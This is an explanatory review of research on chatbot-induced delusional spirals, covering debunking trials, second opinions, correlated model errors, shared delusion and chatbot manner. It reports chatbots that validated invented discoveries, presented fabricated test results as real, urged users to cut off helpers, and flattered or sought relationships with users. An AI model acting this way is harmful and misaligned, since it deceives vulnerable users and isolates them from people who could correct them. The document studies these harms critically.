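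After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the chatbot used rebuttal less than it did in conversations about older theories. It more often stressed what nobody knew yet, asked what evidence would support or weaken the suspicion, and pointed to reliable sources. The researchers didn't test these tactics separately, so something else may have lowered belief. The tactics are still a good model for a chatbot that can't tell whether a claim is true, because it can use them without claiming to know.

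### Why these participants are not like Brooks

None of these experiments specifically recruited people in delusional spirals. The participants held widely shared beliefs about public events, for which plenty of counterevidence usually exists. Chronoarithmics had no published rebuttals when Brooks and ChatGPT invented it. The participants also talked to a new chatbot instructed to disagree with them, whereas a user in a spiral is talking to one that has endorsed the belief for weeks and that the user may see as a friend or lover.

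Even in these favourable conditions, most people kept their beliefs. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, still well above the midpoint. In the 2024 study, the effect was only 5.8 points among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. Someone who has stopped sleeping to work on a discovery probably has more at stake than most of those people.

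The experiments suggest that a reasoned answer is worth giving before a belief becomes fixed, and that sympathy alone will do little to change it. The reply about the parked cars therefore includes an ordinary explanation as well as concern. The experiments don't refute the clinical warning against arguing with a fixed delusion, and no trial has compared the four replies among real people in a spiral.

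### Hard cases

**Fiction and role-play.** A novelist who wants a scene about secret messages in parked cars doesn't need to be told that the pattern is a coincidence. The chatbot should step out of the story when the user asks whether it is true, brings in a real neighbour or plans to act on it. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, ChatGPT instead suggested putting a fictional whistleblower memo into an evidence file. Strong feelings about a character aren't in themselves a warning sign. Nielsen and Osler point out that nobody considers a viewer ill for mourning a film character.

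**Religious experience.** Suppose a user says that God told her to forgive her brother. A chatbot can't test this, and Nielsen and Osler note that standard definitions of delusion don't cleanly exclude religious belief. They argue that clinicians have to judge psychosis against the person's social and cultural background, and that psychosis matters to psychiatry only if it involves distress, dysfunction or suffering. The chatbot can therefore discuss forgiveness within her faith without judging where the message came from. It should respond with concern if she has stopped eating or the voice tells her to hurt someone. It should never speak as God or confirm that she has a divine mission, because it has no evidence for either.

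A report of persecution may be true. Suppose the user in the opening message, who has seen the same grey car outside for eleven nights, recently left a violent husband who drives one like it. A reply about coincidence could put her in danger. The chatbot can't establish who owns the car, but it can take the risk seriously, help her record the number plate, and suggest that she contact the police or a domestic violence service. These steps are also reasonable if she is mistaken, because someone outside the conversation will examine the evidence. In Nicholls and colleagues' scripted conversation, by contrast, the chatbot helped Lee keep a log of "glitches" that only Lee and the chatbot judged.

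When a user claims to have made a scientific discovery with AI, a chatbot has to help them test that particular claim. AI systems proved major open problems in mathematics in 2026, so such a breakthrough is no longer implausible in itself. The chatbot can't dismiss the claim just because the user never finished high school, or accept it because other AI systems have succeeded.

For a mathematical proof, the user can try a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and assumptions. But a chatbot may have defined the terms so that the theorem is trivial, or included the conclusion among the assumptions. The checker would then accept the proof even though it established nothing of interest. An expert should therefore read the statement, definitions and assumptions, which is usually much quicker than reading the whole proof. If nobody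 can state the claim precisely enough to enter it into the checker, as may well have been true of chronoarithmics, the user doesn't yet have a theorem to check.

Brooks's claim about encryption would have been easier to test. Another person could have created a new key pair, encrypted a short message and given him only the public key and the encrypted text. If his method worked, he could have read the message. ChatGPT could still have falsely claimed to have decrypted it, but the other person would have known what the message said.

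### Who decides what is real?

Even a careful reply can make users feel diagnosed by the chatbot. González-Rodríguez and Seeman say that people with delusional disorder often want above all for a psychiatrist to clear them of the label of insanity. Nielsen and Osler worry that talk of "AI psychosis" will make people hide their chatbot use from relatives and doctors, who might otherwise notice a problem early. A chatbot can reduce this risk by discussing the evidence and the lost sleep without naming a disorder. Some risk will remain because the guidance that worked best in Aquilina and colleagues' simulations also made replies more dismissive of users' emotions.

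Secret persuasion would damage trust further, and it doesn't seem necessary. Conversations in *Just the Facts* lowered belief even when participants knew the chatbot would try to change their minds. Rabb and colleagues warn that some believers may see a debunking chatbot as part of the conspiracy. They suggest being open about the chatbot's goals and instructions, which is good advice for ordinary products too.

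The objection about authority is harder to answer because chatbots can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told a chatbot to argue for or against it. GPT-4o with most of its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version had similar effects. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger, so people evidently can't rely on their impression of a conversation to tell whether it is accurate.

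When the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments, its case for conspiracy theories raised belief by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than before, while its debunking worked almost as well. So a rule about evidence can favour the truth without specifying which conclusions are true. But accurate facts chosen to support one side still raised belief, so the rule isn't a complete safeguard. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories, which protects users only if its developer has correctly judged which theories are false. An AI fact-checker classified 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true, so a rule against every conspiracy theory would suppress a few true ones.

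A company that serves hundreds of millions of people shouldn't settle disputed questions by decree. It can require its chatbot to show its evidence, acknowledge uncertainty, and change its answer when a user offers a better argument. The chatbot also doesn't have to defend the official account. After the Trump shooting, chatbot conversations lowered belief in conspiracy theories without detectably raising trust in the official explanation. Developers would still decide which sources count as reliable, so users need some way to challenge those decisions.

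### Losing a belief, or losing a shared world

Correcting a belief may not meet the need behind it. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, compares a conspiracy theory to junk food: "You eat it, but you're still hungry." Losing the belief can also be dangerous. González-Rodríguez and Seeman describe a patient who was convinced that someone loved her, realised after antipsychotic medication that this was unreal, and attempted suicide. A chatbot that changes a user's mind should still ask how they are and who is with them.

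Nielsen and Osler's account of existential drift draws on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies the structure of experience. In their view, the world feels real and shared because other people see it from their own positions and sometimes correct us. For example, a neighbour who parked a car knows why it is there. A chatbot has no such position, but its replies can still make a user feel that somebody else sees what she sees.

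The change may be hard to notice. Some users might feel a growing tension between the world they share with the chatbot and everyone else's. Others might not feel the loneliness that would normally warn them, because the chatbot keeps them company as they withdraw. Nielsen and Osler compare this to joining a cult, except that the user is the only person in it.

If they are right, the user might accept that the parked cars mean nothing, then a week later see a signal in the street lights. The conspiracy experiments offer a little evidence on whether correcting one belief weakens others. In the 2024 study, average belief in 15 other conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points after the conversation, far less than belief in the theory that was discussed. A month after the Kirk experiment, the people who had discussed their theory were no less inclined than the others to suspect a conspiracy behind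 a different shooting, though they scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

These results fit the idea that correcting one belief leaves most of a person's outlook in place, but they can't confirm existential drift, which concerns something deeper than beliefs. Nielsen and Osler describe their account of how it might happen as speculative. Researchers could look for it by following people who have given up a delusion and asking whether they feel at home among other people again.

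On this account, non-collusive empathy also has a weakness when it comes from a chatbot. Nielsen and Osler think chatbots are both comforting and dangerous because they make people feel recognised. Even a kind, honest reply could lead the user to believe that only the chatbot listens. If so, the most valuable part of the reply about the parked cars may be the question about who could come over.

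## Do second opinions and other relationships help?

Asking who could come over is a small step towards diversified interaction, which means spreading questions, confidences and time across several independent people and sources instead of one chatbot. Other sources may provide information the chatbot doesn't. Other relationships may also make it easier to doubt the chatbot, because the user has less to lose if it turns out to be wrong.

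Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of whether second opinions and other relationships protect people against delusional spirals. The evidence comes from studies of the mistakes that language models share, psychiatric case reports, and people's accounts of their own recoveries. A trial should be easier to justify than one that assigns people to flattering chatbots, since researchers could ask half of a group of heavy users to check important claims with somebody else.

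### What each adviser can add

Suppose a user and her chatbot have spent a month designing a motor that seems to produce more energy than it uses. She could ask four kinds of adviser about it.

| Adviser | What it knows | What it has heard | Errors it shares with the first chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model in a fresh chat, with memory off | The same as before | Only her new question | Those from training, but not those from the old transcript |
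| Another company's model | Much the same public knowledge | Only her new question, unless she pastes in the transcript | Many of those from training |
| An engineer | How such designs usually fail, and how to test one | Whatever she sends, which the chatbot may have written | Few, unless the engineer relies on the chatbot's figures |
| A friend or relative | Her sleep, habits and history, but probably not motors | Her account, and what they see for themselves | Few about her, though they may defer to her on the physics |

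Starting a fresh chat can make a large difference, because a long delusional conversation history made GPT-4o much riskier in Nicholls and colleagues' tests. But it also removes warning signs from the conversation, and the same history made GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 more protective. A fresh chat is therefore more useful for checking whether a user's motor design works than for detecting that the user has stopped sleeping.

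Asking the same model repeatedly adds little if the mistake comes from its training. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models on checking mathematical solutions, including altered ones. When the researchers took a majority vote over repeated answers from one model, GPT-OSS 20B, one of its scores on the altered solutions fell from 76% to 32% because the vote made a consistent error more stable. The test covered only mathematics and involved no deluded users, but the same thing could happen to someone who opens five new chats and accepts the most common answer.

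A different model's opinion is no more independent if the model reads the old transcript, as the Times reporters found when they gave other chatbots excerpts from Allan Brooks's conversation. The user should describe the motor briefly, without saying whose it is or what she hopes to hear. She could also ask once as a believer and once as a sceptic, in separate chats. This would expose a chatbot that selects facts to suit the view she expresses, like the one in Chandra and colleagues' model.

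### Three advisers and a false belief

Suppose she is 99% sure that the motor works, or odds of 99 to 1. She consults three advisers, each of whom rejects 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. A rejection is nine times as likely if the motor doesn't work as if it does, so by Bayes' rule each rejection divides her odds by 9. If all three reject her claim, the odds fall from 99 to 11, then about 1.2, then about 0.14. Her confidence falls from 99% to 92%, then 55%, then 12%.

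The first adviser's rejection divided her odds by as much as the third's did, though she is still 92% sure after it and the adviser may well feel that the conversation was useless. A brother who fails to persuade her may have made it much easier for the next person to do so.

The calculation assumes that the advisers make independent errors and that she trusts them. The result changes a great deal without those assumptions:

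| Who rejects the claim | Odds after three rejections | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent advisers | 0.14 to 1 | 12% |
| Three language models that share errors to a typical degree | about 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Three advisers whose answers depend entirely on one shared summary | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| Three advisers she thinks are probably biased | 58 to 1 | 98% |

The estimate for language models uses a formula that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied to panels of models. If *k* advisers' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

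*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes three models worth about 1.7 advisers, so their rejections divide the odds by about 40 instead of 729. This is a rough conversion. Other assumptions about how the errors coincide would leave her odds nearer to 5 to 1.

If the first chatbot's summary settles all three advisers' answers, they have in effect given one opinion three times. The summary is more likely to mislead them into agreeing. For example, it might describe invented test results as real, as ChatGPT did with Brooks's programs. If all three then accept the claim and she thinks they are independent, she will multiply her odds by 9 three times, to about 72,000 to 1, and be worse off than if she had asked nobody.

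The table assumes she sees an 80% chance that each distrusted adviser would reject the motor whether or not it worked. Each rejection then divides her odds that it works by only 1.2. If the chatbot has persuaded her that experts always attack real breakthroughs, rejections could even raise her confidence, because she would expect more of them if the motor worked.

An expert who doesn't reply also provides very little evidence. If experts ignore 98% of strangers' false discoveries and 90% of their true ones, each unanswered email divides the odds that the discovery is true by less than 1.1. Asking one engineer who has agreed beforehand to answer is more useful than sending dozens of emails to famous laboratories.

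### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a user can't assume that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes.

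Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Together, the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent judges, and even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Under the formula behind this estimate, adding more similar models could not raise the figure above about 2.6. The human annotators were worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges across three datasets, which is a reason to ask people as well. However, Kohli counted the annotators' majority answer as correct, which favours humans, and some of the models' shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

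The evidence is less clear on how much switching companies helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used panels of models to check product descriptions, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same one. *SynthAVE*'s panel seems to have included the same models with different prompts, which would raise the correlation within families and may explain the difference. Either way, switching companies doesn't make the second opinion independent.

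Studies also disagree about whether a panel is more accurate than one model. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often went against it. Kohli's panel also either matched its best member or did worse. *SynthAVE*'s panel, however, beat every individual judge.

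The best evidence for asking several models comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Four models each solved a problem once without seeing the others' work, and Liu used the answer most of them reached to choose among 12 solutions by one model. On 30 competition mathematics problems, this gave 17 correct answers, compared with 11 from taking that model's own most common answer and 9 from letting it grade its own solutions. On 674 olympiad problems, the panel was right 72.6% of the time and the single model's most common answer was right 65.4% of the time. On graduate science questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

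These results are easier to reconcile because the studies used different baselines. Kohli and the Colombian study compared the panel with the best single model, which a user can't usually identify in advance. Liu compared it with asking one model repeatedly, which is closer to what people in a spiral do. For them, several models are probably better than one, as long as each sees only the question.

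However, Liu's panel worked best in mathematics because models that were right gave the same answer, while those that were wrong gave different ones. "Does my motor work?" has only one wrong answer, so models that get it wrong will always agree. It would be better to ask each model for a specific number, such as how much power the motor should deliver at a given speed. If three fresh chats calculate very different numbers from the same description, the design probably isn't precise enough to predict anything. Nobody has tested this on delusional claims, but it might have been revealing for Brooks's chronoarithmics.

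### When outside opinions stop counting

Second opinions and other relationships don't help if the user no longer listens to anyone else. Ruane's *Recursive Entanglement Drift* hypothesises that this happens in three stages. First, the chatbot organises and validates the user's interpretation of events. Then the user starts treating the chatbot as a partner, therapist or spiritual guide instead of a tool. Finally, their shared story becomes hard to correct. Ruane uses the term "reality drift" only for this last stage.

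The central idea is "arbitration shift", in which the user increasingly sides with the chatbot when its interpretation conflicts with what a friend or doctor says. In the motor example, a rejection that would once have divided her odds by 9 now barely changes them. If this is right, a second opinion helps most before the user starts relying on the chatbot to judge other opinions, and relatives who wait for unmistakable signs may act too late.

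In *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through spirals. Some had rejected the concerns of people around them, including relatives, and one had tried to get a chatbot to help analyse the spiral. Aquilina and colleagues collected reported cases, including one in which a chatbot encouraged a person with bipolar disorder to cut off helpers and another in which a chatbot described a user's parents as dangerous.

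But people with persecutory delusions often distrust their families even when no chatbot is involved. Ruane presents the framework as a way to generate hypotheses, not as proof of cause. Researchers could test it by regularly asking heavy users whom they would believe if a friend and the chatbot disagreed. If the hypothesis is right, their answers should change before their beliefs become fixed.

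### Separating people who share a delusion

Two people who are close can come to share a delusion, a condition that the psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret named *folie à deux* ("madness shared by two") in 1877. In the classic form, someone with a psychotic illness passes a delusion to a companion who had none. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot, with each reinforcing the other's paranoia. The result is a "single-person echo chamber", in which users' own ideas come back amplified and seem to be somebody else's.

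Dohnány and colleagues supported this with more than 300 simulated conversations of ten turns, in which GPT-4o-mini played both a worried employee and the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. However, the researchers had instructed the simulated users to start with different levels of paranoia and the chatbots to respond in different ways, some of them paranoid. The simulation shows that GPT-4o-mini adapts to a paranoid partner, but not that people do. The researchers leave controlled tests to later work.

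Nielsen and Osler object that the comparison is more figurative than accurate, because a chatbot can't be insane. That is a fair point about diagnosis, but the comparison is still useful in practice because the traditional treatment was to separate the pair, which should be much easier when one of them is a chatbot.

Separating people who share a delusion has mixed results. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, describes one form in which the second person's delusion soon disappears after separation and another in which it persists. It adds that separation alone can be insufficient or make matters worse. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, reviewed 42 published cases. Only 8 of the people who had taken on a delusion were treated with separation alone, and most of the others received medication. Arnone and colleagues conclude that the evidence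 doesn't support separation as a sufficient treatment. But their figures mainly show which treatments doctors chose, and some people who received medication might have recovered without it.

*Shared psychotic disorder in children and young people* (2019) found no difference in symptom outcomes between the 18 of 45 children who were initially separated from the adults involved and the other children. Doctors may have separated the worst-affected children, which could hide a benefit from separation. In *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters*, the second twin improved markedly after separation, but she was also taking antipsychotics.

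Separation can fail if the second person is ill too. In the cases Arnone and colleagues reviewed, more than a quarter of the people who took on a delusion had another diagnosis, such as schizophrenia or depression. Isolation may also matter, because separating a pair who are cut off from other people can leave each of them with nobody. About two-thirds of the pairs were isolated, both in that review (64.3%) and in Silveira and Seeman's earlier one, *Shared Psychotic Disorder* (67.3%).

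The same could happen to a user who simply deletes the app. The evidence on this comes from people who felt addicted to chatbots, not people with delusions. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) examined Reddit posts in which 13 people found breaking the habit helpful and 15 did not.

### How some spirals ended

James, a man from upstate New York who asked to be identified by his middle name, believed that ChatGPT was conscious and spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI. He was still planning this when he read the newspaper article about Brooks. He told NPR that within a few paragraphs he realised the same thing had happened to him. He sent the article to friends, who had known he was excited about an AI project but not how deeply he was involved.

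The article showed James that ChatGPT told other people much the same things, so its words were poor evidence that he had found something unique. It did this without arguing about whether his chatbot was conscious. Such evidence can work faster than a rejection. If a user started at odds of 1 to 99 that she had found something unique, and the chatbot's praise alone raised them to 99 to 1, discovering that it praises everyone this way should return her to 1 to 99. An adviser might therefore do better to show someone a similar transcript than to dispute another equation.

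Giving up the belief can itself be dangerous. Brooks told NPR that he had suicidal thoughts and felt deep shame after ChatGPT admitted that none of it was real. Daniel, a software architect whose six-month spiral with Meta's AI led him to wait in the desert for aliens, told Futurism that he had lost everything. His delusions faded, but he was in debt, out of work and isolated from his family, and his children no longer talked to him.

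Such losses recur in the largest set of reports so far. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts that users, relatives and friends sent to the Human Line Project, the support group that Brooks helped found. Raters found social isolation in 56.8% of the accounts and relationship breakdown in 33.0%. Isolation was far more common in accounts from relatives and friends, whose form asked about it directly. Companionship was the most common reason people gave for using a chatbot, but the reports can't show whether isolation led to the chatbot use or followed from it.

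Only 8 of the 185 accounts mentioned recovery. That doesn't mean few people recover, because people chose to send these reports to describe harm, some wrote while still unwell, and the form for relatives didn't ask about recovery. The raters also often disagreed about whether an account described a recovery.

By January 2026 the Human Line had about 200 members, including people who had been through spirals and relatives of people who had. They talk in text channels and weekly audio calls, and the moderators say the group doesn't replace therapy. James values the disagreement and the slow replies, which he calls "friction". Friends don't always provide this, as *folie à deux*, a delusion shared by two people, shows. A group of believers could also reinforce a delusion as well as a chatbot can, but the Human Line's mixture of members makes that less likely. Some newcomers still speak reverently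 about their chatbots, which upsets members who have lost a husband or wife to one. James thinks these encounters show people where a spiral can lead.

Nobody has compared the group's members with similar people who didn't join, and those who join may already have begun to doubt. James contacted the group only after he recognised himself in the article, so the group may have helped him rebuild his life, but it did not end his spiral.

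## Should products limit intense use of one chatbot?

Friends and support groups can do little for someone who spends nearly every waking hour with a chatbot. Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for more than ten hours a day at the height of his spiral. ChatGPT could have stopped the session, suggested a break, or responded in ways that made it easier to leave. Which of these would have helped depends on what makes intense use harmful.

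Long hours of use, emotional dependence and exclusivity often occur together, but they are distinct. A programmer may spend eight hours a day with a chatbot and feel nothing when it goes offline, while a widower may talk to one for ten minutes each night and be distraught when the company changes it. Either person could also develop exclusivity, which means that the chatbot has replaced other people as a source of advice and company.

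Exclusive use of one chatbot probably carries the greatest risk of false beliefs. In the calculation based on Chandra and colleagues' model, a steady supply of outside facts could remove the tipping point. Time matters partly because it lengthens the context, and in *DelusionEval* longer histories were associated with more delusional content. Dependence may make people reluctant to doubt a chatbot they would hate to lose. But the trials on companionship and dependence didn't measure delusions, so they provide only indirect evidence about spirals.

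### Friendliness in measured doses

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's manner creates attachment by varying how relationship-seeking one model was. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and shows a personal interest in the user.

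Their method resembles the one behind the Assistant Axis. They found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to relationship-seeking. Adding it once (a dose of +1) produced the most relationship-seeking version of the model, subtracting it once (−1) produced the coldest, and a dose of 0 left the model's behaviour unchanged. In a preliminary study with 297 people, relationship-seeking increased steadily with the dose and the replies stayed coherent. Users' messages are also less likely to override a change to the activations than an instruction in the system prompt.

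In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five chatbot versions for five to ten minutes every weekday, completing 21 sessions over four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier sessions. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

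The table compares people who had any of the relationship-seeking versions with those who had any of the colder ones. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome in the four-week trial | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Found the chatbot engaging | +7.4 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Felt understood by it | +10.3 |
| Felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intended to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
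| Saw it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Thought AI seemed conscious | +11.0 |
| Believed AI really was conscious | +4.9 |

The friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because people came to find the colder ones more engaging. Sadness at the end of conversations grew in every group, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

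Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less. They classed 23% of participants as showing this pattern. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a colder one, one more would show it.

The comparison with addiction seems premature. Most of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people may be sorry to see any pleasant routine end. The 23% isn't alarming in itself, because sorting people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell creates four groups, and chance alone could put about a quarter of them in each. The difference between the randomly assigned versions is better evidence, but it is small.

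A month with the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way). Loneliness and social connection didn't clearly change either. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month very slightly worse off than those assigned to politics (0.06 standard deviations), but no worse off than people who had only one conversation. The researchers suggest that emotional chats may take time from something more useful instead of doing direct harm. This explanation is uncertain because they did not randomly assign people between the month-long and single-conversation studies.

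The findings about consciousness are the most relevant to reality drift, since all 19 users in the Stanford group's logs treated their chatbot as sentient. Kirk and colleagues showed experimentally that a chatbot's manner can push people towards that belief. A single conversation had no detectable effect on whether people believed AI was conscious a month later, so repetition may matter. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, but they had spent less than four hours with the chatbot in total.

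Attachment peaked at a dose of around +0.5, and the strongest dose, +1, put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The typical 2025 model behaved like a dose of about +0.28, so ordinary assistants may already be fairly close to the level that creates the most attachment.

### Do agreeable chatbots replace other people?

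Attachment to a chatbot would be less worrying if people kept confiding in their friends. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested whether they do with 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Three groups each discussed personal dilemmas with a different version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions. One version affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot.

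People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), but they did not spend detectably less time with other people.

A drop of 0.19 points is small, and nobody knows whether it would grow over a year. The study also compared two chatbots, so it can't show whether people would have been happier without one. But the chatbot kept no memory between sessions. A product that remembered its users might have a larger effect, though memory made little difference to most outcomes in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

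In a shorter experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a problem with a chatbot and then imagine talking to a friend, partner or relative about it. After a sycophantic conversation, people expected to need more effort to make themselves understood and felt less need to discuss the matter further. The second effect could be serious if someone brought a false belief to such a chatbot, because they might not mention it to a friend who would question it.

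Letting users choose a more critical chatbot would probably not solve this. When 500 people tried three chatbot styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

Cheng and colleagues likewise found that sycophantic replies made people about 13% more willing to return to the same source with similar questions. Their title says that sycophancy "promotes dependence", which is a stronger claim than this measure supports. Participants only rated, after one exchange, how likely they were to come back, and people may return to an adviser simply because they like it.

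### Are long hours harmful in themselves?

The largest trial on this question, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, found only a correlation. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants who used it for longer were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

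The researchers did not assign anyone to long or short sessions, so these results don't show that the extra time caused the harm. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and started chatting more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or a holiday could explain that.

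They did randomly assign the form of the conversation (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and its subject. With time held constant, voice users were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a 4-point scale, and slightly less dependent. People assigned personal subjects were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. But holding time constant removes part of the expressive voice's effect, because that voice led people to talk for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text.

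The bigger problem is that nobody in the trial used the chatbot as intensely as people do in a spiral. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. At his peak, Brooks spent at least twenty times as long as that user. The trial therefore can't show whether a safe limit exists or where it would be.

Its results give a reason to watch for more than romance and confession. Among people who talked for longer, those assigned impersonal topics became more dependent than those who chose their own. Brooks's conversations were about mathematics, so a rule that covered only talk about feelings would have missed most of them.

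### Breaks and session limits

Break reminders are the mildest way to reduce time spent with a chatbot. OpenAI introduced them for long sessions in 2025, but no published trial seems to have tested whether they shorten conversations or protect anyone. A reminder after three hours could also come too late, because a chatbot can start flattering a user much sooner, as it did with Brooks.

A firm limit would do more to protect sleep, which several people in the reported cases had lost. This may be the best reason to have one. An overnight pause would also give the user some hours away from the chatbot's explanations. But if the user resumes the same chat in the morning, the model reads the same history and may continue where it stopped.

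Research on other products suggests that limits work better when users are willing to follow them. In *No More FOMO* (2018), Hunt and colleagues asked student volunteers to limit three social media apps to ten minutes each per day. After three weeks, they were less lonely and depressed than students who had used the apps as usual. Zendle and colleagues (2023) studied a compulsory limit, China's 2019 restrictions on how long minors could play video games, and found no credible evidence that heavy play declined in the part of the industry they examined. A chatbot user convinced of an urgent discovery is more likely to resist a limit than accept it, and can open another company's chatbot when the first one stops.

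### Changing how the chatbot presents itself

The evidence for changing the chatbot's manner is better than the evidence for restricting hours. In Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’*, Jared Moore, who led the study of the 19 users' logs, lists affectionate language and a mistaken belief that the AI is sentient among the hallmarks of these spirals. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a less relationship-seeking model reduced both attachment and belief in AI consciousness. The trial also suggests that users would lose little, because participants found the colder versions just as helpful and liked them more as the weeks passed.

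A company that judges a new model by first impressions could easily miss this, because the friendlier versions had their largest advantage in the first session.

Toning down a chatbot shouldn't mean making it cold. At the end of the four weeks, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% for the other versions. When a user wants to leave, a brief, friendly farewell is probably best. The chatbot shouldn't plead, say that it will be lonely or raise a tempting new subject.

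In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow design rules of this kind. Among other things, the rules say a chatbot should not claim human experiences or emotions, flatter users, present itself as a substitute for human relationships, or use "engagement hooks" to prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. They took 322 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations and had language models write another 647 based on similar ones. A language model then checked 26 models' replies to these messages for violations.

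| Model | Share of checks violated |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| Grok 3 | 67.3% |

Grok went from the worst result to the best in 19 months, so developers can evidently change this behaviour quickly. On average, models did much worse on the rules that matter most for exclusivity. Across all 26 models, replies broke the rule against replacing human relationships in 63% of the relevant checks, and models failed just as often to say that they were AI when a user seemed to be treating them as a person. Claude Opus 5.5's failure rate on this second rule was 16.3 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.7's, although its overall failure rate was slightly lower.

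These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues chose messages and rules on which at least one of three older models had already failed. A violation also doesn't prove harm. For example, the rules forbid "we" where it implies that the chatbot is human, though some people would consider the word harmless.

The researchers also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns. Grok 4.7 again did best, but violated 20.1% of the checks. Part of the increase comes from the scoring, since one bad reply anywhere in the conversation counted as a violation. Five turns is still very short compared with a spiral. A model that passes these checks may also still fail to contradict a false belief. An earlier version of Grok, 4.20, often endorsed delusions in *DelusionEval*, and Huang and colleagues' results don't show whether 4.7 has improved in that respect.

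Their design rules also tell companies to avoid excessive notifications and support users' own time limits. They did not test these rules, because a judge can't see notifications or time limits in a single reply. They also did not test whether a chatbot that encourages users to see friends leads them to do so. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial gives a reason for caution, because people's satisfaction with human company changed but the time they spent in it did not. A suggestion may need to be as specific as "Could you show this to your brother tonight?" to change what someone does.

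### Who must be reminded of what

Lawmakers have acted faster than researchers, and several laws now require reminders. As of December 2026, their main requirements differ in whom they protect and what companies must say.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What the company must do | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | All users, but only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human | Say that it is artificial and not human | No interval given |
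| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are under 18 | Say that they are interacting with AI | No interval given |
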